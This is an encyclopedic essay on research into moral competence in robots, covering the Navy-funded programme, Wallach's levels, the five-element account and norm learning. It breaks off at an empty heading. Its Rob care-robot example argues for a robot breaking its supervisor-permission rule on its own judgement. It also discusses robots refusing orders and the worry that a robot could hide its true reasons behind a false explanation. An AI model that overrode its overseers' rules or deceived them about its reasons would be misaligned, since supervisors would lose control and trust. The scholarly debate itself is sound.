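# Research on moral competence in robots and the objections to it

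## What the research programmes set out to study

Researchers who work on moral competence in robots study which capacities let people know, apply, act on and talk about the moral norms of their community, and whether a machine could have some of them. This work is called machine morality or machine ethics. A neighbouring field, robot ethics, deals with how people ought to design, use and treat robots. Both fields are young. In *The rise of robot ethics* Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, counted 41 academic publications on ethics and robots up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to 2014. Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), described machine morality as a series of philosophical reflections with a few experiments mixed in. In 2014 the US Navy funded a large attempt to base machine morality on experiments.

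### The wounded Marine

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) presented that attempt to the press through a hypothetical case. A robot medic is generally responsible for helping wounded American soldiers on the battlefield. On a special assignment to carry urgently needed medication to a nearby field hospital, it meets a Marine with a fractured femur and must decide whether to delay the delivery to help.

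Suppose the robot stops and examines the leg. It concludes that the Marine could die from bleeding inside the thigh without traction, a steady pull that draws the broken bone back into line. But traction will cause intense pain. May the robot inflict that pain?

A human medic would settle the second question quickly, since medicine often hurts people in order to save them. The first is harder, and the published case omits the most important facts, which are how many patients are waiting for the medication and how long they can wait. The case still shows how many abilities a robot would need to act sensibly. It would have to recognise that a casualty by the road bears on what it ought to do, even though its orders mention only a delivery. It would have to weigh an explicit order against a standing duty, and predict what would happen if it stopped and if it drove on. If the medication arrived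 late, it would also have to explain why to the field hospital.

The case involves no enemy or weapon. Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher and critic of armed drones, told a reporter that it was a good example, but that he was concerned about such a system being extended to weapons that decide whom to kill.

### The Navy programme and its team

The programme behind the case was called "Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots". Tucker reports in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* that the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, awarded it $7.5 million over five years. The money came through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a Department of Defense scheme for teams that span several universities and fields.

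Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, led the team. Malle at Brown and Selmer Bringsjord, a logician who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), were the co-principal investigators. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, and Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher at Yale, were consultants. Paul Bello oversaw the grant for the Navy.

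Scheutz described moral competence roughly as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. According to the Tufts HRI Lab, the programme aims to identify the principles underlying human moral competence, model them in interactions between people and robots, and demonstrate new computational ways for robots to reason and act ethically. It was to end with demanding demonstrations in which robots would act well while conditions changed and goals and values conflicted.

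### What each discipline was to contribute

The research began with psychology because scientists had no agreed account of human morality for engineers to copy. Malle told Stacey, in an interview for Brown's news service, that his laboratory would study how people acquire and represent norms, what core vocabulary they use for moral matters, and how they go from judging an act to talking about it. The group had already searched thesauruses, lists of basic English and everyday conversation for moral words, and was starting to formalise a theory of blame so that a computer could run it.

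Bringsjord was responsible for the logic. A robot can do only what someone can express mathematically, so he began by translating moral theory into formal languages. He wanted every decision of the robot to pass a very fast ethical check, with slower and more expressive reasoning for the cases that the check flagged. His reason was that people build autonomous robots to avoid having to tell them what to do, and no finite list of rules written beforehand can cover every situation in a war. The RAIR Lab, his laboratory at RPI, gives the example of a robot that is obliged to help all injured soldiers and finds two of them but has only one health pack. It cannot meet the obligation in full, but it must not freeze and help neither, as a naive rule-follower might.

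The work also covered emotion. Mei Si, who models emotions computationally at RPI, was to help express states such as vengefulness in logic. The RPI group planned to show two robots at an engineering conference in Chicago that May. One would give in to the temptation to take revenge. The other, controlled by the team's moral logic, would be equally tempted, in whatever sense a program can be, but would not act violently.

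The computer science and robotics work would build on DIARC, a cognitive architecture that Scheutz's laboratory already had. A cognitive architecture is a software design that joins a robot's perception, language, reasoning and action. The moral components were to run inside DIARC, alongside the parts that recognise objects, speech and small gestures of the face and hands. Scheutz's group would also study how people react to robots and why they grant or deny them moral agency.

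What philosophy and law were meant to contribute is less clear. RPI's announcement names Knobe and Mikhail without describing either one's task. Wallach, who was not on the team, had described in general terms what such experts bring to this kind of project. In his account, a moral philosopher works out what a machine would have to compute to follow a given ethical theory, and a lawyer or judge supplies cases that show how the same law applies in different circumstances. In slides for a talk on the subject, Bello listed the experts he wanted: moral psychologists, social neuroscientists, developmental psychologists and experimental philosophers. These experts all study how people actually judge, and the list includes no ethicists, who study how people ought to judge.

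### How the parts were to join

The plan was a cycle in which psychologists study people, logicians and computer scientists formalise the findings, roboticists build the result into a machine, and psychologists then test the machine on people. The questions Malle gave Stacey for that last stage were whether people find the robot's judgements trustworthy and its explanations convincing, and whether they would leave someone they love in its care.

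A study of moral vocabulary shows the first steps in practice. Malle reports in *The rise of robot ethics* that Voiklis and colleagues asked 300 people about 28 verbs of moral criticism, such as "blame" and "reprimand". Each participant rated all 28 verbs on one of 12 properties, such as how strong the critic's emotion was or how bad the offence had been. Participants' ratings agreed closely, and the 12 properties reduced to two dimensions: how intense the criticism is, and whether the critic addresses it to the offender or to others. An engineer can then give a robot the few most typical verbs from each quarter of the resulting map, instead of a whole moral dictionary, and treat other words as near neighbours of those verbs.

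Vocabulary is probably the easy case. Malle warned Stacey against expecting a single algorithm or an add-on "moral module". He expected a distributed network of processes for perception, norms, learning, decision and communication, because he thinks human morality works that way. If he is right, a robot's moral competence is limited by its perception and language.

The loop also depends heavily on its first stage, which went slowly. In January 2019, in the last year of the grant's term, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) stated that no solid cognitive or computational model yet existed of how people represent, activate and learn norms. The programme had produced dozens of publications by then, on subjects from conflicts between norms to robots that refuse orders, but it still had only a list of requirements for the model of human norms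 that the engineers were supposed to build from.

### Why the Navy paid

Bello told Tucker that self-driving cars were already legal in several US states while researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics and the law, and he did not want the military to be "caught similarly flat-footed" where lives were at stake. The argument included unarmed robots from the start, since a robot in a disaster may have to choose whom to evacuate or treat first. He expected most of the use to be in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, but added that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table", meaning robots in combat zones.

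Bello's slides, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, date from shortly after the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive barred semi-autonomous weapons from attacking targets that an authorised human operator had not selected. Bello saw no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force, and he thought that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion. Yet he also presented the research as a direct response to the directive. He wrote that existing work consisted of "point solutions", programs that put regulations, rules of engagement or the law of war into formal terms, and that none of it came near general moral competence or common sense. The stated motive for the programme was therefore weapons policy, although its examples came from medicine and rescue.

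Bello also wanted to stop debating whether anyone ought to build machines that can handle moral situations. He thought people were already building them, and that the useful question was how to do so with the least harm. He partly accepted another speaker's remark that dumb autonomy is dangerous autonomy, at least where machines work closely with people, and he described his own job as making autonomy less dumb. His position is sensible for an engineer who has to work with the machines that exist, but it is a weaker reason to close the debate, because the Navy was one of the bodies that decided whether such machines were built.

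### Norms, agents and patients

Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. Enough members of the community must follow the instruction and demand this of each other. The demand separates norms from habits. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference because nobody demands it of anyone else, whereas standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. Values such as fairness or dignity are broader than norms and cover many actions across many contexts.

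When the same researchers asked people what one should do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms that people named belonged to only one scene. Agreement also varied among the eight leading norms for a scene, with prevalence falling from 94 per cent for the first to 21 per cent for the eighth. These early results suggest that a robot would need a very large number of small local norms, and that "what the community expects" becomes vague fairly quickly below the top few.

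The definition does not require a norm to be good. A cruel rule meets both conditions if a community follows it and insists on it. Wallach notes that some philosophers, citing David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is", deny that facts about how people make moral decisions can establish what is right. The Navy team was studying those facts. Malle says he is looking for the competences people expect of one another, not one true moral competence. This makes the project feasible but does not answer the philosophers' objection.

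A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, can be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. Most adult humans are both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. The Marine in the battlefield case is clearly a moral patient, and would be one even if unconscious, but whether the robot is a moral agent is disputed.

*From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* recounts that Allen and colleagues coined the term artificial moral agent (AMA) in 2000 for future systems that are sensitive to moral considerations as they carry out their tasks. The term now means a machine built to make moral decisions without direct human input. The name is a little unfortunate because it seems to grant that these machines are moral agents, which is disputed. Someone can build an AMA in this sense and still hold that it is not morally responsible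 for what it does.

### Wallach's three levels

Wallach treats moral agency as a matter of degree. According to Yale Scientific, a student magazine that interviewed him, he places every piece of technology on two scales. Autonomy is what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is what inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little of each, because it can switch on a furnace and sense temperature, though nothing one would call ethical. He distinguishes three levels further up the scales.

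*Operational morality* is the lowest of the three. The designers do all the moral thinking in advance. They can foresee every situation the machine will meet, and they program the right response to each. For example, the designers of a robot that looks after elderly people know that a patient will eventually refuse to take a medicine, so they decide beforehand what the robot should do. At the time of the interview, when Google was testing self-driving cars in Nevada, Wallach held that even the most advanced machines had not got beyond this level.

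At the level of *functional morality*, a machine meets situations its designers did not foresee and has to assess the moral considerations itself before it chooses. The robot medic is an example only if no one has written a rule for Marines with broken legs on delivery runs; with such a rule, the same robot in the same situation would be at the operational level. The line between the two levels therefore depends as much on what the designers anticipated as on what is inside the machine. A review of Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that they concentrate on functional morality because it requires an agent to monitor and regulate its behaviour in the light of possible harms and neglected duties, but does not require consciousness, a requirement that could rule out artificial agents from the start.

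A robot with *full moral agency* would be sentient and could answer for its acts as a person does. A robot medic of this kind would understand what the Marine's death meant, and people could fairly blame it for driving past. No such robot exists, and the examples come from fiction. Stenseke's doctoral thesis at Lund University in Sweden, *How to build nice robots*, approaches artificial moral agency partly through Klara, the robot companion who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*.

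The Navy programme aimed at moral competence at the functional level. Its founders wanted robots that could deal with unforeseen situations and explain their actions afterwards, and they could pursue this without first deciding whether such robots would be moral agents in the full sense.

### Comparable programmes

Other groups have studied parts of the same problem. Before the Navy grant, the Army funded work by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on armed robots that obey the law of war. He wrote in 2007 that such machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers, though they would not be perfectly ethical. In 2014 Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot that simulated the results of its possible actions and moved to stop a second robot, which represented a person, from falling into a hole.

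The closest successor in the United States is In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. DARPA (2022) observed that two experienced officers in the same situation may reasonably decide differently, and set out to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions align with those of trusted human decision-makers. The standard thus changed from the norms of a whole community to the attributes of particular experts. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with triage (deciding whom to treat first) in small military units and then move on to mass-casualty events. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, still described the aim in terms of battlefield triage. The second phase had turned to cybersecurity by January 2026, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, a software company that took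 part in the first phase. Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, began in 2024 and works on tests and benchmarks instead of robots.

Civilian efforts are smaller than the Navy's. Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)* describes a Duke University team that asked, as one of its three main questions, how a system can take account of people's different moral responses. A Swedish research programme on AI and society sponsored Stenseke's thesis.

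| Programme | Funder | Years | Disciplines | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's work on armed robots, Georgia Tech | US Army | From 2006 | Robotics, military ethics, law of war | Robots that obey the law of war better than soldiers do |
| Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots | US Office of Naval Research | From 2014, for five years | Psychology, logic, computer science, robotics, with advisers from philosophy and law | Identify what human moral competence consists of and build parts of it into robots |
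| Winfield's ethical robot, Bristol | UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, in part | From 2014 | Robotics | A robot that predicts the results of its actions and prevents harm to people |
| Moral Artificial Intelligence, Duke | Duke University (Bass Connections) | 2018–2019 | Computing, philosophy, game theory, psychology | A robust "moral AI" to direct autonomous agents |
| In the Moment | DARPA | From 2022 | Decision science, computing, military medicine | Algorithms for hard decisions that match the key attributes of trusted humans |
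| *How to build nice robots*, Lund | Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program | Thesis of 2024 | Moral philosophy, computer science | Work out how machines can have capacities for moral reasoning and action |
| ASIMOV | DARPA | From 2024 | Autonomy testing, ethics, law | Benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a system is for it |

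## The case for moral competence without full moral agency

The Navy programme needed an account of moral competence that engineers could use, and Malle and Scheutz supplied one in a series of papers between 2014 and 2019. They argue that robots that work among people need moral capacities, and they specify which ones.

### Why a care robot would need moral capacities

In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle describe Rob, a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. Rob must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, but must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. After a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. Rob tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. Rob knows that the drug is appropriate and would do no harm, but must either break the permission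 rule or leave the patient in needless pain.

The paper puts the case into deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. Write O(A) for "the robot ought to do A". Rob has two conditional duties:

- If it has no permission, O(not give the drug).
- If the patient is in pain, O(give the drug).

Both conditions are true, so both duties apply, but no action satisfies both. A robot that merely collects its duties and carries them out is stuck. The duties become logically contradictory once one adds Kant's principle that "ought implies can", because it implies that Rob can do both things when Rob cannot.

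The same principle, "ought implies can", might also give Rob a way out. Rob ought to obtain permission but cannot, so that duty lapses. Scheutz and Malle then let Rob also drop the ban on giving medication without permission, and record its reasoning for the supervisor. Dropping the ban on these grounds is doubtful, because Rob can obey it by doing nothing. The real reasons for giving the drug are that the patient is suffering and the drug is harmless, and Rob has to weigh those facts against the rule. This difficulty supports the paper's larger point that a fixed set of rules will not be enough.

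The argument extends beyond Rob to any decision that affects several people. If the consequences of the options are changed until each one harms someone and spares someone else, the robot faces a dilemma, whatever its designers intended. When both acting and not acting would hurt somebody, an order to do either is enough to create a dilemma. Designers therefore cannot exclude such cases just by giving the robot a peaceful job. Scheutz and Malle give no figures on how often these cases occur. The argument also applies to a robot vacuum cleaner, though it has little urgency there.

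Malle gives a further reason why designers cannot write all the answers in advance. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), he says that a clothes iron that switches itself off after a while already has the simplest form of machine morality, since it prevents harm. A robot that nurses or teaches people needs more, because people behave too variably for anyone to program a response to everything they may do. It has to make its own decisions, and to make them acceptably it has to know the norms of the people around it. Knowing those norms would also help it predict what people will do, since norms constrain much of their behavior.

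The conclusion depends on an assumption in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (Malle, 2015) that societies lack the money and staff for education, medicine and the care of elderly and disabled people, and need technology to help. Someone who rejects this assumption could accept every other step and still conclude that robots should stay out of those jobs. But for anyone who does mean to deploy them, choosing to leave out moral capacities would cause foreseeable harm to patients and pupils. Brown University (2014) quoted Malle as saying that, for robots that interact with people and increasingly make their own decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical".

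### From agency to competence

Earlier work on machine morality mostly asked whether a robot could be a moral agent. Scholars proposed embodiment, consciousness, a soul or free will as conditions, but Malle thinks that many of these raise more questions than they answer. The word "moral" is at least as problematic, since defining it requires choosing an ethical theory or explaining the good that a moral agent pursues. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz add that the usual definitions conflate an agent's ability to decide and act, its mastery of norms, and whether other people are justified in judging what it does.

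Proponents of this view argue that researchers should ask which of the capacities that people expect of one another a robot has, rather than whether it is a moral agent. They define a competence as a capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks, and a robot can have it in part or to a degree. People accept this in children, who acquire moral abilities in stages. A robot might judge other people's conduct well but be unable to plan its own, or make good decisions but be unable to explain them. A hospital and a security firm may also need different competences, so a robot that is adequate in one may be inadequate in the other.

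Researchers can study the capacities that make up moral competence in people, build versions of some of them in robots, and keep checking whether people accept those robots as partners. Acceptance is an uncertain guide to competence, however, because people may like a charming robot that judges badly or reject a competent one because of its appearance.

### The five elements

The fullest accounts list five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication.

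People hold norms at several levels. Malle and Scheutz give the examples of a concrete rule against eating with one's fingers, a broader principle of politeness to the elderly, and the abstract value of respect. Each setting activates a different set of norms and slightly changes their relative importance, and people recognise the setting from cues such as the room, the time of day and who is whose boss. Children start with concrete norms. They rarely hear general principles but often hear "that's not nice", and the strength of an adult's reaction teaches them which rules matter most. Malle considers it pointless to program this network of norms into a robot beforehand, because it is enormous and people adjust it whenever norms conflict. He imagines robots that are "raised, not programmed", which would have to learn from novels, films and conversations, from questions they put to large numbers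 of people, and from teachers.

An observer could credit a robot with a norm system if the robot recognized which norms apply where, adapted familiar rules to new settings and changed its priorities with the context. In 2015, Malle and Scheutz thought the AI of the time could do this in a limited field such as home care. Malle, Rosen and colleagues later proposed, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, identifying the norms that matter in a community, having the robot learn them, and repeatedly using the community's feedback to evaluate how well it complies.

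The vocabulary covers norms ("fair", "obligation"), violations ("reckless", "thief") and responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). Adults use it to teach norms, to argue about which norm has priority, and to accuse or excuse one another. A robot needs to detect such words when people use them, because they are a reliable sign that something morally significant is happening, and it needs to use some of them itself. The easiest test is whether it can sort and connect large numbers of moral words in written text. Passing would be weak evidence, since a program may put "culpable" in the right category without being able to identify who is culpable. Malle and Scheutz expect more convincing proof from how a robot judges, decides and talks.

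Moral cognition consists of two kinds of judgement. People quickly register that something bad or forbidden has happened. Blaming somebody for it takes longer, because they must work out whether that person caused the event and whether she meant to. They then look for her reasons if she acted intentionally, or ask whether she should and could have prevented the event if she did not. A robot would have to divide what it sees and hears into separate events, compare these with the norms for the setting, and then reason about causes, intentions and what might have happened instead.

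Malle and Scheutz illustrate this with a shopper called Sharon, who took a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 per cent of people judge that she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt removes the remaining doubt, because the need is her reason for stealing it. If she instead forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, it was an accident. A credible robot would start by presuming, as most people do, that she acted intentionally. It would confirm this in the first case, reject it in the second, and disapprove more strongly of the theft. Malle and Scheutz think people might trust a robot to work as a security monitor if it spotted violations reasonably well, but would want more from it before letting it make decisions.

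Good judgement does not guarantee good conduct. Young children notice many broken rules but still find it hard to fit the rules into their own plans. Mood, habit, imitation and group pressure influence adults' decisions alongside reasons, and people need empathy and self-control because norms often conflict with what they want. A robot need not have wants that conflict with norms, but it would need to make reasoned choices. It would represent the problem and its options, look for missing information, weigh values and probabilities, and settle on a course that it could still revise. Malle and Scheutz take these steps as the visible signs of the fourth element. In their view, moral decisions are ordinary decisions in which norms guide and limit the choice.

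Malle ranks communication very high, because the main social function of morality is to let people regulate one another's behaviour, and they do that largely by talking. They accuse, deny, justify, apologise and make amends. A robot would have to tell its intentional acts from its accidents, since people expect different explanations for each. If Rob gave the drug without permission, it would have to justify the act to the supervisor. If it dropped the bottle, it would have to give a cause that excused the accident and say how to prevent another. It would have to give these explanations in terms of beliefs and goals that a person can follow, whatever formal language it reasons in.

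Malle suggests that a robot could test its actions in advance. If it can foresee a person's objection to an action and find an explanation that the person would accept, the action meets a social criterion for moral behaviour. A robot could pass this test with a false explanation, though Malle hopes that truthful explanations will be the default. In *Robot Morality*, a critique in the journal *Ethics in Progress*, Schmiljun (2017) asks what would stop an autonomous robot from hiding its true reasons when a higher norm seemed to require it.

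### How the list changed

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) lists four components of moral competence, the first of which combines norms with the language for discussing them. *Moral competence in robots?* (Malle, 2014) separates norms from vocabulary, making five components, and the 2015 papers use the same list. *Learning How to Behave* (Malle and Scheutz, 2019), a chapter in a German handbook of machine ethics, also has five elements but sorts them into two constituents and three activities.

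| Version | Components | Place of affect |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, 2014 | Norms with their language and concepts; cognition and affect; decision and action; communication | Joined to cognition |
| Scheutz and Malle, 2014 | A "moral core" of concepts, norms and words; judgement and reasoning; affect; planning and decision; communication | A component of its own |
| Malle, 2014; Malle and Scheutz, 2015 | Norms; vocabulary; cognition and affect; decision and action; communication | Joined to cognition |
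| Malle, online 2015, in print 2016 | The same five, with vocabulary before norms | Joined to cognition |
| Malle and Scheutz, 2019 | Constituents: norms, vocabulary. Activities: judgement, action, communication | In no component's name |

Most of these changes are rearrangements, but the role of vocabulary did shrink. In the 2015 account, an agent needed moral words to represent norms at all, and to use them in judging and deciding. In the 2019 account, it needed the words primarily for communication, while norms remained necessary for judging, deciding and communicating. This partly answers Schmiljun, who had asked why a machine should learn millions of ambiguous human words when binary code is more precise. The machine should learn them because it has to talk to people, but on the 2019 account it may be able to do much of its reasoning without them.

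The 2019 chapter is also more sober about results. It describes the moral competence of the robots of the time as rudimentary at best.

### Less than agency, and more

The five elements do not include consciousness, a soul, or free will in the philosopher's sense of a choice that prior causes leave open. Malle reports that most ordinary people take free will to mean only the ability to choose and to act on the choice without much obstruction. He also thinks of blame as teaching, since it gives the offender reasons to act differently next time. A robot that can take criticism into account in its next decision is therefore a sensible target for blame. It needs enough self-knowledge to access its own reasoning and remember it accurately, but it does not need a sense of who it is.

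The list, however, requires more social skill than the usual idea of a moral agent does. A hermit who never explains himself to anyone can do right and wrong and be responsible for it, but he would do poorly on moral communication.

One might object that a robot programmed to be unselfish cannot help acting morally and so never really chooses. Malle replies that no programmer can provide for every possible future, so the robot will sometimes do wrong from ignorance and, with feedback, do better later. He adds that in a dilemma it must choose between imperfect options, and that either choice may be defensible under some accepted norm. These replies show that the robot would make decisions and could make mistakes, but they will not satisfy someone who thinks that a moral choice requires the temptation to do wrong.

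Researchers who study moral competence can put aside the question of moral agency while their robots are simple, but it becomes harder to avoid as the robots improve. Schmiljun points out that a robot with all five elements of moral competence would have most of the characteristics philosophers use to define a person, and he believes people would then have to accept it as one. Malle partly agrees. He thinks it may become unethical to deny highly competent robots all moral standing, though their rights might be limited and vary with their role. But Schmiljun's conclusion follows only if capacities are enough to make a person. Anyone who also requires consciousness can accept that a robot has all five elements and still deny that it is a person.

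### Communities with bad norms

Malle writes on Robohub that a robot should learn the norms of its community, just as a newborn does. Schmiljun wonders whether that means all the norms on the planet or a different set for each country. A harder case is a community whose norms are bad, such as one whose members humiliate a minority and insist that everyone join in. A robot that learned this rule, applied it, acted on it and defended it in conversation would have all five elements, so it would be morally competent by definition. Malle and Scheutz can accept this result because they never claimed to define one true moral competence.

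Yet they want more from robots than conformity. Malle hopes that robots will refuse immoral requests and unlawful orders, politely and fearlessly, because they lack the human need to please. He cites a US Army report from the Iraq war on soldiers' reluctance to report violations by others in their unit, even violations of human rights. A robot that reported them would break the unit's norm of loyalty, and the unit would probably reject it. Malle proposes that the robot first earn the soldiers' trust and then tell them openly that it is obliged to report. Here he sides with the law against the unit. But the robot belongs to the unit, the army and the country at once, and an instruction to follow "the norms of its community" does not specify whose norms take priority when they conflict.

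The levels of the norm system offer a partial solution. A robot could reject a cruel local rule because it conflicts with fairness or respect, which the same community claims to value. Human reformers have often argued this way. The method works where a community's values are better than its practices. If its highest-level values are also cruel, the five elements give a robot no basis for rejecting them, and people outside the community have to decide whether anyone should build such a robot. Malle expects societies to debate what robots are for and who gets them. Until they have done so, calling a robot "morally competent" describes its skill with a community's norms but not what that skill is used for.

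### Does a robot need feelings?

The name of the third element included affect until 2019, but Malle and Scheutz doubt that a robot needs affect of its own. They find no compelling evidence that moral judgements depend on emotion, and people can make such judgements with little of it. Schmiljun objects that Malle pays too little attention to emotion, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments showed how much of human judgement is intuitive and emotional. The two positions are compatible, because emotion may drive most human judgements even if a judgement is possible without it.

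Malle cites a study of criminal psychopaths as evidence that moral judgement is possible without emotion. The study does not establish the same for moral conduct, because a person may know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Malle argues separately that people need empathy and self-control to restrain their selfishness, and that a robot without selfish desires has much less need of either.

A robot still has to account for other people's feelings. Scheutz and Malle made affect a separate component in 2014 partly because a robot needs a model of how people react emotionally to violations, so that it can predict what they will expect and do. It must also control its tone. Malle and Scheutz imagine a robot stating coldly that a man deserves a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face. The judgement is correct, but the delivery could upset a human partner, and failing to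 show suitable concern may itself violate a norm. Elsewhere Malle counts the absence of anger as an advantage. A robot on patrol with a police officer could warn the officer of an imminent violation without others hearing, and the officer would have less reason to become defensive. The robot apparently has to learn from context how much feeling to express.

A robot's lack of feeling matters most for trust, because people trust someone who responds to suffering with empathy far more than someone who assesses it coldly, even if the cold assessment is right. Malle wants robots to earn this trust without reciting a script or deceiving anyone. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who explained many mental concepts through behaviour, he proposes to find out which behaviour people treat as a sign of caring. Candidates are attending to someone, putting that person's needs first, and helping. A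 robot that reliably does these things cares if caring consists of such conduct, but is only pretending if caring has to be felt, however helpful it is. Psychologists can test which behaviour convinces people, but their experiments cannot settle which view of caring is right.

### Lind's theory as an alternative

Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, agrees that robots need moral competence but objects to defining it by a list. He argues that words such as "elements" and "components" suggest separate objects that a designer can exchange or leave out at will. He prefers the theory of the German psychologist Georg Lind, who defines moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of inner moral principles, through thinking and discussion instead of violence or deceit.

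Lind describes two aspects of moral behaviour, competence and orientation. Moral orientation is the principle a person prefers to act on. Lind adopts six types from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, ranging from avoiding injury to oneself, through respect for the laws and order of one's society, to universal principles of justice. Competence is the ability to apply an orientation consistently as situations change, while taking account of relevant differences between them. The two aspects cannot exist separately, as components could. Whatever Rob does about the painkiller, its decision will show both which principle it favours and how well it applies that principle.

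Defenders of the list can answer much of this. Malle thinks some of the elements depend on others. Judgement, decision and communication all require norms and vocabulary, and he mentions further "complex dependencies" that he has no space to examine. He allows that a robot may have some competences and lack others, but the same is true of a child, and it does not follow that a designer can remove any element without affecting the rest. Schmiljun's objection has also changed. In 2017 he took Malle to require all five elements for any moral competence.

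Malle's list even includes something close to orientation. Schmiljun himself compares orientation with Malle's system of norms, and competence with Malle's elements of judgement and decision. He treats vocabulary and communication as tools for judgement and decision, and concludes that the two accounts can merge. Malle's list is still the more useful starting point for an engineer. Schmiljun concedes that Lind was writing about human beings, and he leaves open which of the six orientations a robot needs and how to turn them into algorithms.

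Lind's theory is stronger on consistency. A robot might have all five elements and still apply a rule strictly to one patient and loosely to the next, and the list does not specifically identify this as a failure of competence. Lind's theory also ranks principles. Because it places universal justice above the law and order of a particular society, a robot built on it would have grounds to resist a cruel community. But the ranking depends on Lind's large assumption that all six orientations are universal and part of the common heritage of human beings. Malle and Scheutz need only the much weaker claim that people expect certain capacities of one another. Their account is therefore easier to test and to build on, but it gives them no standard for condemning the cruel community.

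## How moral competence is built into a robot

Norms are the first of the five elements of moral competence that engineers have to build, because judgement, action and communication depend on them. Engineers have tried two main ways to make a robot act on norms. Scheutz's group at Tufts and its partners give the robot explicit norms and make it reason with them. Winfield's group in Bristol makes the robot simulate the results of its possible actions and rule out the harmful ones.

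### What a robot has to store

To follow a rule such as "be quiet", a robot needs to know where the rule applies, how strongly people insist on it, and whether it requires, forbids or only permits something. In 2019, Malle and colleagues worked out what a robot must store to do this. They write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context, and 𝔻 is a number from 0 to 1 giving the action's status in that context. A value of 0 means the community forbids the action, 0.5 means it leaves people free to choose, and 1 means it requires the action. Values in between stand for weaker demands, which English speakers express with phrases like "frowned upon" or "suggested". As a hypothetical example, answering the phone might score 0.1 in a library and 0.5 on a jogging path.

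The robot also needs an estimate of how many people follow the norm. One proposal expresses this as a confidence interval around the estimate of how strongly people demand the behavior, which treats it as uncertainty about that strength. Strength and prevalence usually rise together, but people sometimes keep demanding a behavior after many of them have stopped doing it. A robot that only counted how many people comply would then underestimate the norm's strength.

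A robot must quickly activate the right norms at the right moment. People can do this automatically. Seeing litter on the floor activates the norm against littering, and seeing a library activates the norm of silence. A robot could first collect enough cues to decide what kind of place it is in and then load the norms for that place. Or it could let each thing it sees, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, activate the norms associated with it, and rely on the combination of things present to activate the right set of norms.

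A robot that compared every action it considered with every norm it knew would soon have too much to compute. Malle and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which requirements create goals, and stronger requirements create more urgent ones. Before pursuing any other goal, the robot would compare it with the short list of requirements for the current context and ask a person if it found no match. This saves a great deal of computation, but it is safe only if the robot has recognised the context correctly.

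### How a robot could learn norms

People learn norms from explicit instruction, from what others do, from the consequences of what they do, and from approval and disapproval. All four sources have gaps. People seldom state norms aloud. Watching them shows what many of them do but not why. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line reflects a norm. One clue is that the people in line are acting against their own preference, since they would all rather have the ice cream at once. Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, because people who obey one usually do nothing that a robot could observe. Disapproval reveals a prohibition only after somebody has broken it, and people express little disapproval in the orderly communities where one would most want to train a robot.

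Standard learning algorithms add further problems. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's values from their behaviour. Malle and colleagues point out that in a classroom it would suggest that the teacher is violating norms, because she does not behave like the students. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and receives rewards or punishments, would mean letting the robot experiment on people. Both methods give the robot a tendency to act in a certain way rather than a norm it can state, so it cannot distinguish a norm from a habit or detect that two norms conflict.

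They therefore recommend a hybrid. Researchers would identify the basic norms for a particular role in a particular community and build them in, and the robot would learn more through instruction, observation and feedback. This is less ambitious than Malle's picture of robots that are "raised, not programmed", but it is sensible because a care robot has to behave acceptably from its first day.

### How DIARC handles an instruction

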